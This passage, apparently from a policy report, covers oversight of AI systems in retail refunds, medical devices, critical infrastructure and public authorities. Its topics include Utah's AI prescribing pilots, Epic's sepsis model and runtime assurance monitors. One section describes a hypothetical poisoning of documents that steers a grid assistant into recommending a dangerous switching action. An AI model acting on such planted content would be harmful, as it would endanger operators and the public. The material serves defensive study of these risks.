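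Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of its requests for a single action. This suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones, but it doesn't prove it, since users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach and not because they have spotted a danger. It is still a reason for the shop to show staff the whole case for a £180 refund instead of asking them to approve each lookup.

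Users are already moving away from step-by-step approval. Anthropic studied how people used the agent before automatic checking became the default. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. Some of that rise may only reflect people changing a default setting they disliked, according to the copy of the study in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that the longest stretches of independent work nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The typical stretch remained about 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki that summarises the study.

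Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to watch the agent and step in when needed instead of approving each step. That can work for a programmer, who can usually restore an earlier version of a file. It does little when an agent issues refunds, because a refund goes out in seconds, which leaves little time to step in.

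Srivastava would count human approval as a safeguard only after someone has measured it at a realistic workload, with deliberate errors mixed in. The shop could add one false refund request each working day and block the payment without the approvers knowing. If staff caught 54 of 60 over three months, their true detection rate would probably be between about 80% and 96%. Someone outside the approvers' team should run the test. If the approver can't block or reverse a refund, the shop shouldn't count the approval as a safeguard.

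## Health tools

A doctor who approves an AI system's prescriptions can miss a mistake as easily as a shop worker who approves its refunds, but a wrong prescription may injure a patient. Medical device law therefore requires more evidence before launch, and more monitoring afterwards, as software's role shifts from paperwork towards treatment.

### From paperwork to treatment

Regulators classify medical software mainly by what its maker intends people to do with it.

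| Use | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking appointments and billing | Not a medical device | Not a medical device | Not a medical device |
| Advice to a clinician | Often exempt if the clinician can check the reasons; otherwise usually class II | Class IIa, or IIb or III if a bad decision could cause serious harm or death | Often class I, under rules from 2002 |
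| Treatment without a clinician's decision, such as automatic insulin dosing | Class II or III | Class III if the device both measures the patient and sets the treatment | Class IIa or IIb |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews few class I devices before sale. The maker of a class II device usually has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, a route known as 510(k). Class III devices need their own evidence that they are safe and effective. In the EU, an outside body must assess any device in class IIa or above, and that requirement also makes AI in the device high-risk under the AI Act. In Great Britain, makers of class I devices declare their own compliance, so software that advises doctors can reach the market there with much less scrutiny.

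The American exemption covers advice whose basis a clinician can review independently. A tool that lists the guidelines for a patient's diagnosis may qualify, but a sepsis alert generally doesn't, because a nurse has no time to check the basis for it. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on some software that recommends a single option. The FDA's rules on reporting injuries don't apply to exempt software, so the hospital may be the only organisation monitoring it.

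Once a medical device is on sale, the EU requires its maker to update a safety report at least every two years for class IIa devices and every year for classes IIb and III. Great Britain has had similar rules since June 2025. The US relies more on reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. The FDA can also order a maker to study a device in use, but Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* notes that the agency considers this power limited and lacks the resources to do much more of this work.

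### Changes the FDA approves in advance

Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025) explain in *FDA Oversight* that the FDA designed its rules for devices that stay the same. AI makers often want to retrain their models, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission. Since 2022, US law has let makers avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews with the device.

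Suppose a company sells software that flags collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays. Under the FDA's guidance, its plan needs three parts. The description of modifications lists the intended changes, such as retraining on new images and adding one named type of scanner. The modification protocol describes how the company will collect data, retrain the software, and test and release each change, with pass marks set in advance. The impact assessment evaluates the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. For example, a more sensitive version may find more collapsed lungs but also raise more false alarms.

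| Later change | What the company may do |
|---|---|
| Retrained model passes every test in the plan | Release it and keep a record |
| Retrained model misses a pass mark | Keep the old version |
| Named scanner added, and the tests pass | Release it and update the instructions |
| Software extended to children | Make a new submission |
| Company replaces the agreed test with an easier one | Make a new submission |

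The company must also explain how it will monitor the updated device in use and tell users what has changed. The FDA can require the company to give notice if the device doesn't work as the plan intended. The guidance doesn't set one monitoring frequency for every device, so the frequency depends largely on what the company proposes and the reviewer accepts.

Small losses can add up over successive updates. If six updates each lowered sensitivity by one percentage point, it would fall from 92% to 86%, so the plan should compare every version with the one the FDA originally authorised. The company also needs fresh test images from time to time, because a model that engineers repeatedly adjust to pass one test can do well on that test but poorly on other images.

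### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from Nolla Health diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams and gels for it. State law would normally prevent this, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes specified rules for 12 months. The agreement states that this relief is not an endorsement.

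In Utah's pilot of an AI that issues initial prescriptions, human review decreases in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). According to the state's *Frequently Asked Questions* on its AI pilots, however, two independent physicians must approve each early prescription, and the final stage has monthly rather than weekly checks, covering at least 10% of cases. To leave the first stage, a pilot needs at least 95% agreement between the physicians and the AI, and no missed "hard stops", which are rules that block the AI from prescribing.

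The state keeps the possible harm low by limiting what the system may do. The system can't prescribe pills or controlled substances, and it must refuse or refer patients who are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne. Patients can ask for a free consultation with a physician at any time. If a severe reaction, data breach or critical failure occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours and return to full physician review. Every prescription goes out under a named physician's licence, and the company can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for medical harm.

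An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, shows why regulators need to define the number of cases carefully. Doctronic could originally leave the first stage after 250 prescriptions in total. The state now requires 250 within each group of medicines. With ten equal groups, the old rule would have required only 25 cases in each. Even if none of those had an error, they would support an upper limit of only 11% on the group's error rate. With 250 error-free cases, the limit is 1.2%. Utah's medical board urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. In reply, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every refill.

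### What 500 clean cases leave out

If 100 acne cases produce no wrong prescriptions, the zero-failure bound on the error rate is about 3% at 95% confidence. After 500 cases without an error, it is about 0.6%. The 400 patients between the 100th and 500th cases receive a prescription before a physician reviews it. If the true error rate were 3%, about 12 of these patients would get the wrong treatment. That may be acceptable for a cream that irritates the skin, but it wouldn't be for a blood thinner.

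If physicians notice only half of the wrong prescriptions, 500 cases with no errors found support only the claim that the rate of wrong prescriptions is at most 1.2%. A physician who sees the AI's answer first may be especially likely to agree with it. Nolla could measure how many errors physicians catch by inserting deliberate ones, as the shop could for its refund approvals.

Rare reactions may not appear at all. If a treatment seriously harms 1 patient in 1,000, there is only a 39% chance of seeing a case among 500 patients. Harm can also come after the review. For example, a patient may become pregnant after answering the system's questions, while she is still using a cream that pregnant patients should not use.

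The state's requirement of 95% agreement with physicians is much looser than a requirement of no failures. A system could disagree with physicians in 25 of 500 cases and still pass, and its true disagreement rate could then be as high as about 7%. Many disagreements may be harmless, since two doctors can reasonably choose different creams. The hard stops, where the system should refuse an applicant, matter more, but the test includes fewer of them. If only 5% of applicants should trigger one, 500 applicants would include about 25 of them. Even if the system stopped all 25, its true rate of missed stops could be as high as 11%. Testers could get a better estimate by inventing 300 applicants the system should refuse.

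After the 500th patient, how quickly anyone notices a change depends on how many prescriptions physicians audit. Suppose the system writes 200 a month and physicians audit 20. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, the next audit would have a 64% chance of including an error. Repeating the 300 test cases before every update would be better protection than waiting for the audit.

### Why hospitals struggle to measure accuracy

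An acne prescription is fairly easy to check because a second physician can usually judge it at once. A hospital may have to wait years to check a cancer prediction, and some patients will have moved to another hospital by then.

Treatment can also change the outcome that the model predicted. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors treat them early and prevent 20 of those cases. Only 20% of the alerts then appear correct in the records, although 40% were. The model therefore looks less accurate when doctors respond well to its alerts, and retraining it on these records would lead it to underestimate the risk for similar patients.

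The hospital can get a baseline by running the model before launch without showing staff its predictions. That baseline becomes outdated, though, and once staff have seen the alerts work, it may be unethical to withhold them to collect a new one. Introducing the alerts ward by ward, in random order, would let the hospital compare patients' outcomes with and without the alerts until every ward has them.

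Healthcare IT News' *HHS to fund AI-enabled medical device maintenance tools* reports that differences between hospitals in patients, equipment, working methods and computer systems can reduce a model's accuracy. A single hospital may have too few cases to detect the problem. If a small hospital treats 50 sepsis patients a year and its model flags 17 of them, the true detection rate could be from about 21% to 49%. The hospital would need several years of data, or other hospitals' results, to know whether its model was unusually poor.

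### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known failure of this kind involved a sepsis prediction model from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the model with little independent evidence of how well it worked. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019.

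Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but the result at Michigan was 0.63. This measure is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, so about seven in eight of the flagged stays were false alarms. It missed another 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of the total.

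Even when an alert was correct, doctors often already knew the patient had sepsis. Only 183 alerts were for patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. Staff would therefore have had to respond to 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment the model might have sped up.

The study used past records from one health system, so it couldn't show whether the alerts helped or harmed patients. Epic objected that the study had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. The objection is fair about the threshold, but changing the threshold can't raise the area under the curve. The objection also implies that the model's safety depended on work each hospital had to do itself.

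In 2022, Epic released a new version and recommended training it on a hospital's own data before use. Even a mediocre prediction can help if it reaches someone who can act quickly. In a randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) showed Epic's sepsis warnings to doctors and pharmacists for some patients but not others. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the rest.

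Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found another problem with the original model. When they included only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, the area under the curve was 0.62. When they also removed predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, the model did no better than chance. It had probably been relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a blood test. A hospital that scores predictions from the whole stay can therefore get a good score for a model that rarely gives early warning.

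### What hospitals check for themselves

Local checks have become more common, but surveys provide little information about their quality. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 survey. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to run these checks. In the US government's figures for 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, and roughly four in five of these reported checking accuracy or monitoring models after launch. The rise may partly reflect different ways of counting, and a hospital that tested a model once in 2024 might not have checked it since.

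A smaller survey suggests that many hospitals don't know how often their tools fail. ECRI, a non-profit that studies patient safety, asked 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance, whether they had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading in the past year. Of these, 31% said they had, 34% said they hadn't and 35% were unsure. An AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care, according to 9%. These people may have answered because the subject already worried them, so the percentages are a poor guide to hospitals in general.

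A shared registry can help with the shortage of cases. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry collects AI results from participating sites, compares them with radiologists' reports, and shows each site how its figures compare with other sites'. It also collects details such as scanner type, which can help explain why a tool does worse at one site.

The registry records how often a tool's answer matches a radiologist's. This is easier to collect than a confirmed diagnosis, but it can hide errors, such as when both miss the same small tumour. Radiologists who see the tool's answer before writing their report may also agree with it more often than they would have alone. A site could check for these problems by asking another radiologist to read a random sample without seeing the AI's answer, and by following some patients until the diagnosis is certain.

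Someone must also have the power to act on a bad result. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, urges hospitals to decide before launch who may take a device offline. A clinician may be able to ignore one alert, but suspending the tool across a ward and later switching it back on are separate decisions. The hospital needs a named person for each, including at night.

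### The move towards checks after authorisation

The evidence the FDA sees before an AI device launches is often thin. A 510(k) clearance doesn't require prospective testing on people (American Hospital Association, 2025, *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). Clinical performance studies were available for only 55.9% of 903 AI devices when the FDA cleared them (Hayes, 2025, *Study*). Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. Three had studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. An outcome trial would be excessive for software that measures the width of an artery, but three is very low for the whole field.

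Recalls suggest that AI devices deserve the closest monitoring in the first year after authorisation. A study summarised by the American Hospital Association found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled, in 182 recall events, and that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The newest devices had not been authorised long enough for some later recalls to happen, which makes the early share look larger.

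In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives. Later that year, it asked the public how to measure the devices' performance in real use. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising the guidance is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 financial year.

On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in practice. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 of them. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that under the contract ECRI will set up an advisory group of US hospitals, analyse 12 months of data from devices in use and publish dashboards. *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026) adds that ECRI will test selected devices in its own laboratory.

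Hospitals can join until March 2027. If they supply new data rather than past records, a hospital that joins at the end will complete its year of data in March 2028. The volunteers will probably be hospitals with good data and staff to spare, so the dashboards may make devices look better than they are at other hospitals. ECRI could reduce this bias by paying some small and rural hospitals to take part. The project also gives the FDA no new power to require fixes.

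Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US all shifted more of their oversight from approval to real-world use during 2026. Yesil's site reports that draft guidance in England would let the NHS use five AI tools for prostate cancer imaging in a two-year trial instead of adopting them fully. A time limit like this is useful because it requires a decision when the trial ends and gives the maker a reason to collect evidence.

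### Earlier access and who pays for it

The case for earlier access is strongest where patients would otherwise go without care and mistakes are easy to reverse. A patient in rural Utah who can't get an appointment may gain more from a supervised acne service than from several more years of trials. The case is much weaker for a sepsis model, because patients can die before the hospital has enough data to see that the model is failing.

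Earlier access also shifts work from makers to hospitals. If a hospital has 30 AI tools and spends four hours a month checking each, it needs 1,440 staff hours a year, close to one full-time post. A large teaching hospital can probably spare those hours, but a small one may have to choose between buying tools it can't monitor and going without them, and either choice leaves its patients worse off.

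The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health organisations, wants the FDA to focus on higher-risk devices and address hospitals' lack of money and infrastructure, according to 24x7 Magazine. Its members would benefit from lighter duties, but the request fits the evidence that poorer hospitals do less local checking.

Paragon Health Institute proposes cutting costs by monitoring only devices that are both unpredictable and capable of real harm. Makers would rerun their original tests on some of these devices, less often as a device proved stable, and hospitals would pool results for others in a shared registry. The proposal's weakness is that it defines unpredictability as giving different outputs for identical inputs. A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong about a new hospital's patients. Rerunning the maker's original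 tests would not reveal these errors, because those tests use data from the original patients.

Hospitals may also lose some of the information they need. Schabacker wants suppliers to provide something like a nutrition label that shows what went into a model. But a US rule on health software, to which ECRI responded in February 2026, proposed removing more than half of the certification criteria, including requirements on clinical decision support. Each hospital would have to find out for itself anything that suppliers stopped disclosing.

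Makers could pay an independent registry a fee for each device, with higher fees for higher-risk devices and grants for small hospitals that supply data. Makers would pass part of the cost on to hospitals through higher prices, but each hospital would no longer have to find its own staff and expertise. The registry should choose which cases to check, so that a maker couldn't direct its money towards the sites where its product does best.

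## Critical infrastructure

The operator of a power grid or a chemical plant may have only seconds before a wrong instruction injures someone. Unlike a hospital, which can usually return to older methods while it investigates a faulty AI tool, the operator can't always switch the system off. Periodic checks are too slow to catch a wrong instruction in time, so engineers rely on automatic limits and monitor those limits to make sure they still work.

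### Why infrastructure is harder to monitor

Operational technology (OT) is the equipment and software that measures and controls physical processes, often through devices such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. Much of it predates modern AI. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, notes that older equipment often lacks standard data formats, so its readings are harder for an AI system to use. The AI may also respond too slowly for the process.

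Engineers can rarely test on the real equipment because it runs day and night. If a water plant shuts down for maintenance once a year and its AI supplier sends an update every month, at least eleven of the twelve updates will go live without a trial on the plant's own pumps. CISA recommends testing first on separate equipment, and later on more realistic set-ups that include real hardware. These tests are worthwhile, but they cover only the faults that somebody thought to include.

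Failures also spread between systems. A power cut can stop water pumps and phone masts, and engineers may need the phones to restore the power. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026), a review of 226 sources on AI and infrastructure security, argues that AI adds connections that maps of physical links don't show, such as a model or data stream that several operators share.

### Advice and direct control

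An AI adviser recommends an action and leaves the decision to a person, while an AI controller takes the action itself, such as opening a valve. CISA's guidance gives examples of AI at several levels of an industrial site.

| Where the AI runs | Example | Who or what acts on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the machine | Detecting abnormal readings, balancing loads | Often the controller itself |
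| Control room | Warning of early signs of a fault | The operator on duty |
| Whole site | Predicting when a pump will need repair | Maintenance planners |
| Business network | Analysing data exported from the plant | Office staff |

Companies typically use small predictive models in the first three places and large language models in the last. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can invent plausible but false information. It also advises companies to limit how much AI controls equipment without a person involved, since a problem can escalate before the operator knows about it.

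An AI adviser can be dangerous even when a person makes the final decision. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that helps a grid operator diagnose faults. An attacker alters one of the documents the assistant uses, causing it to recommend a switching action that is dangerous but looks like normal procedure. The operator, tired of alarms and short of time, accepts the recommendation. If the operator has 20 seconds to act but would need two minutes to check the advice against other instruments, the AI is effectively in control, even if its formal role is only to advise. A company should therefore consider the time available for checking when it decides how much authority an AI system has.

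False alarms reduce that time further. When faults are rare, most warnings can be false, as with the agency's error detector. Maintenance planners have time to check each warning, but an operator who gets many false alarms during an emergency might start ignoring every warning.

CISA advises companies to list every AI component and whatever depends on it, log inputs and outputs, and set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. It also advises them to send data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. This is sensible for an AI that only gives advice, because an attacker who takes it over then can't use it to reach equipment such as pumps. But the guidance is voluntary and sets no numerical thresholds or monitoring frequencies, so two companies could follow it and have very different levels of protection.

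### Safety integrity levels

Industrial engineers set requirements more exactly. The international standard IEC 61508 covers functional safety, which depends on equipment working correctly when needed, such as a valve opening before a vessel bursts. Engineers give each protective function a safety integrity level (SIL), which limits how often it may fail dangerously.

| Level | If the function rarely has to act: chance of failure each time | If it acts often or continuously: chance of dangerous failure per hour |
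|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Suppose the pressure in a chemical vessel becomes dangerous once every ten years, and the company will accept a burst no more than once in 20,000 years. The relief system may then fail at most once in 2,000 emergencies, which puts it at SIL 3.

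Real emergencies are too rare to prove reliability, so engineers calculate it for hardware from the known failure rates of its parts. For software, the standard prescribes design, review and testing methods that become stricter at higher levels.

Those methods are hard to apply to a learned component. Reviewers can trace a line of ordinary code to the requirement it fulfils, but a neural network's behaviour comes from millions of numbers that no engineer wrote. Its training data may also contain few real emergencies, the only times a relief system is needed. Retraining can change how the network responds in cases the engineers did not mean to affect.

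ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, distinguishes AI that existing safety standards can cover, AI that would need additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. The report sets no requirements, but the two bodies have been working on a specification that would, ISO/IEC TS 22440. CISA found in its December 2025 guidance that international AI standards still mainly suited ordinary IT, and that AI systems might not meet the safety standards for OT.

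For now, a company should usually assign the SIL to a simpler function that protects people when the AI is wrong. The AI's reliability still matters because it affects how often the simpler function has to act. If a new AI controller pushed the vessel to a dangerous pressure every month instead of every ten years, a relief system that fails once in 2,000 times would allow a burst about every 167 years. The company should count how often the relief system has to act, since a rise could undermine the safety case even if the system had worked every time.

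### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance lets a complex AI controller run a process while a simpler monitor decides when to switch to a safe controller. At each reading, the monitor checks whether the safe controller could still keep the process within its limit if it took over now. If waiting for another reading might make that impossible, the monitor switches immediately. The AI gets control back only when a fixed condition is met or a person approves. Engineers don't have to understand the AI in detail, but they do have to verify the monitor, the switch and the safe controller.

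Suppose the vessel's pressure must never exceed 10 bar, and the AI can raise it by at most 0.2 bar per second. The safe controller stops the rise by opening a relief valve.

| Cause of further rise or error | Time | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| The latest reading may be old | 0.5 seconds | 0.1 bar |
| The monitor decides and switches | 0.5 seconds | 0.1 bar |
| The valve opens | 3 seconds | 0.6 bar |
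| The sensor may read low | None | 0.1 bar |
| Total | 4 seconds | 0.9 bar |

The monitor must therefore hand over at 9.1 bar. If a person who needed 30 seconds to react replaced the monitor, the pressure could rise by 6.7 bar before the valve opened. With the allowance for the sensor, the person would have to step in at 3.2 bar, which would probably make the vessel useless. Thapa and colleagues likewise argue that companies should measure the whole time from unsafe behaviour to containment, including the time people spend interpreting an alert and getting approval.

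The 0.9 bar margin is correct only if the figures used to calculate it remain correct. If the valve ages and takes six seconds to open, the pressure could reach 10.6 bar. Staff should therefore time the valve regularly and treat a slow result as a failure of the safety case, even if the pressure has never come near the limit.

A faulty sensor can make the monitor fail. If the sensor sticks at 8 bar, the monitor won't act even as the vessel bursts. Using the middle reading of three sensors protects against one that sticks, but not against a blocked pipe that feeds all three. The problem is worse when the danger is harder to measure than pressure. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a guard for a self-driving car may need AI to detect other vehicles. They would protect that guard with simpler or different guards, ending with conventional components that engineers can verify.

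Operators also need a safe state to hand over to. A faulty train can usually stop, but an electricity grid can't stop without cutting off hospitals, and a nuclear reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. In these cases, the fallback has to keep part of the service running. CISA recommends a return to conventional automation or manual control, but warns that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills to run equipment by hand. A company that counts on manual control should have its staff practise it and measure how long they take.

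### The Reactor Oversight Process

American nuclear power stations have used automatic shutdowns for decades, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts them. Since 2000, the NRC has run the Reactor Oversight Process (ROP), under which plant owners report performance indicators every three months. NRC's *ROP Framework* explains how inspectors check these reports and examine what the indicators don't cover. Each indicator or inspection finding gets a colour, from green through white and yellow to red.

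One indicator is the number of unplanned scrams, or rapid reactor shutdowns, per 7,000 hours of operation (roughly a year). A reactor with three scrams in 6,000 hours scores 3 × 7,000/6,000, or 3.5. The thresholds come from the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024).

| Colour | Scrams per 7,000 hours | Basis for the lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 3 | None |
| White | Over 3 | About 95% of plants had stayed below it |
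| Yellow | Over 6 | Estimated yearly risk of core damage rises by 1 in 100,000 |
| Red | Over 25 | Estimated yearly risk of core damage rises by 1 in 10,000 |

The white threshold identifies an unusual plant, while the other thresholds reflect danger. Crossing the white threshold gives the NRC a reason to ask questions well before a plant becomes unsafe. Some indicators have no red threshold because nobody could connect them to a particular level of risk.

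The colours determine how much extra inspection a reactor gets. A reactor with only green results gets the baseline inspections. The NRC groups its checks into seven areas of safety, and three white results or one yellow result in the same area count as a serious decline, according to its *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*. Regional offices handle the first two steps above the baseline. At the last two, senior managers from headquarters get involved, and the NRC can suspend a plant's licence. A good record can't reduce inspections below the baseline, because even a well-run reactor could do enormous harm.

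The NRC also found that indicators can change behaviour. Some in the industry worried that counting manual scrams would make operators hesitate to shut down a reactor in trouble. The NRC tried a replacement for six months but kept the original indicator because the replacement would probably have missed some scrams. A plant could also score well in emergency drills by coaching the same few people for every drill, so the NRC added an indicator for how many of the plant's emergency staff take part.

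Indicators also miss some problems. When the NRC compared the original set with its earlier judgements of 17 plants, the indicators could generally separate the best plants from the worst but were weaker at distinguishing average ones. The NRC had rated some plants poorly because of design problems that no indicator measured. Such gaps are the main argument for keeping inspectors on site.

### Results, criticism and the 2026 cuts

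American reactors have become safer by several measures since 2000. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) reports that the number of events that could have led towards an accident fell by about 60% over 25 years. Scrams (rapid reactor shutdowns) have been about half as frequent since 2020 as in the oversight programme's first five years. In 2025, 90 of 95 reactors were in the best performance category and the other five were in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

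These figures don't show how much the oversight helped. Plants also improved their equipment and maintenance over the same period, and there is no comparison group of reactors without the programme. Counts of minor findings are even weaker evidence, because they depend on how much inspectors look and what they choose to record. Minor findings reached a low in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections.

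The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) criticised the programme for letting problems last. Nearly a fifth of operating reactors had spent at least 40% of the previous decade outside the best category. The organisation's *Reactor Oversight Process* also notes that the programme improved on the previous system, under which the NRC rated each reactor about every two years. The NRC now rates each reactor every three months, with a required response to poor results. More frequent ratings can reveal problems sooner, but the plant still has to fix them.

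In March 2026, the NRC approved the largest change to the programme since it began. This change, those made in 2025 and changes to security inspections together reduce baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. A typical two-reactor site previously had 2,012 hours a year, so a cut of that size would leave about 1,250. Under NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), an engineering team will carry out a 175-hour inspection every three years instead of every year. If a fault that only this team would find appears at a random time, the average wait for the next inspection rises from six months to eighteen.

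The NRC also raised the threshold for recording minor problems. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes new numerical thresholds that should make inspectors' decisions more consistent. Owners must still correct the problems, but inspectors will record fewer findings even if plants perform as before. Anyone who compares the totals before and after 2026 could mistake the effect of the new rule for an improvement in safety. At least one staff member formally disagreed with the screening proposal.

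The case for the cuts rests on the long-term fall in scrams as well as the lack of findings. Scrams are hard to hide and easy to count, so their fall is good evidence that plants run better. But the staff paper acknowledges that these trends can't show exactly how many inspection hours are needed. The paper also proposed ending the separate inspection of owners' indicator data, because that inspection had found few important errors, and moving its main elements into other inspections. The NRC should keep a regular check of that kind, since it now relies more heavily on data from the owners.

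In a September 2026 letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effects of its many reforms. The Commission has ordered a broad assessment, and staff may adjust inspections again if safety declines significantly. A serious decline could take years to show in accident data, so minor faults and delayed repairs would be more useful early signs.

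Even a mature programme can miss its own targets. The NRC's *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (2026) reports that the agency rated itself red on completing baseline inspections in 2025, mainly because of a government shutdown. Any organisation that depends on frequent human checks needs a plan for periods when nobody can do them.

### Shared models and suppliers

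The NRC assesses each reactor separately, and most companies assess their AI systems the same way. Separate assessments can miss the danger that arises when many low-risk systems depend on the same model or supplier.

Suppose 20 power companies use AI to plan maintenance. In any week, each system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly taking a generator out of service. The grid can lose three generators without trouble but not four. If the systems fail independently, the chance of losing four or more in the same week is about 1 in 200 million. If all 20 use the same model and fail only when it receives a faulty update, they fail together, and the chance rises to 1 in 1,000. That would happen about once every 19 years on average.

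Each company has the same risk of an error in both cases, and the average number of errors across the grid is also the same. A company's own records would give it no reason to assign the planner a higher consequence level. Only someone who knew that all 20 companies used the same model could see the difference.

A shared supplier creates the same problem, as the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare failures showed for ordinary software. Companies can also share a dependency without knowing it. Two products from different suppliers may use the same language model, data centre or document library. Thapa and colleagues report that tools for listing an AI system's components are still immature. Such a list can show where a model came from, but doesn't prove that the model behaves safely.

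AI systems might also make a disturbance worse by reacting to one another. If several protective systems reduce demand at once, they could overcorrect and trigger a second round of responses. Thapa and colleagues consider this plausible but acknowledge that evidence on how AI failures spread is sparse. Only 23 of their sources covered the subject, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence, so researchers can't yet say how often such failures will happen.

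Using different models would reduce the risk, though perhaps by less than companies expect, because models with similar training can make similar mistakes. Staggering updates is probably cheaper. If only two of the 20 companies received each new version in its first week, a fault that appeared quickly would disable only two generators, a loss the grid could manage, but a fault that stayed hidden until a heatwave could still affect all 20.

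A limit outside the AI would protect against both. The grid operator could refuse any request that would take a fourth generator out of service, whichever model produced it. The operator could also keep a register of which companies use which models and versions, and raise the consequence level of a shared model even if each use is low-risk. The companies may not want to disclose their suppliers to one another, so the register would need to be confidential.

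## Decisions by public authorities

A public authority owes people more than an accurate system, because someone who claims a benefit or applies for a visa can't choose a different government the way a power company can buy a different AI model if it distrusts a shared one.

### What accuracy leaves out

When a shop's refund agent treats customers badly, some of them leave and the shop sees its sales fall. A benefits office gets no such warning, because its claimants have nowhere else to go.

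A public authority's decision has legal force. A refusal stands until someone overturns it, and the state can often take a debt out of a person's wages or next benefit payment. An office that correctly guesses that someone owes money still needs evidence and legal authority to collect it.

The people a bad decision harms most may be the least able to complain. They may be ill, unable to pay for advice, or afraid that a complaint will count against their next claim. Ljungholm (2026) argues that opaque systems make the right to be heard an empty formality, and that enforcement authorities lack the training and resources to check how complex algorithms work.

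A benefits office that uses AI to help decide claims therefore needs five safeguards besides accuracy checks. Each protects the claimant and gives the office information.

| Addition | What the claimant gets | What the office can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A plain statement that software helped to decide | Whether people object to its use |
| Reasons | The facts and the rule behind a refusal | Whether the software used the wrong facts |
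| Appeal | A fresh decision by someone who can change the result | Which decisions fail a second look |
| Subgroup monitoring | Protection from faults that mainly affect people like them | Which groups suffer more errors |
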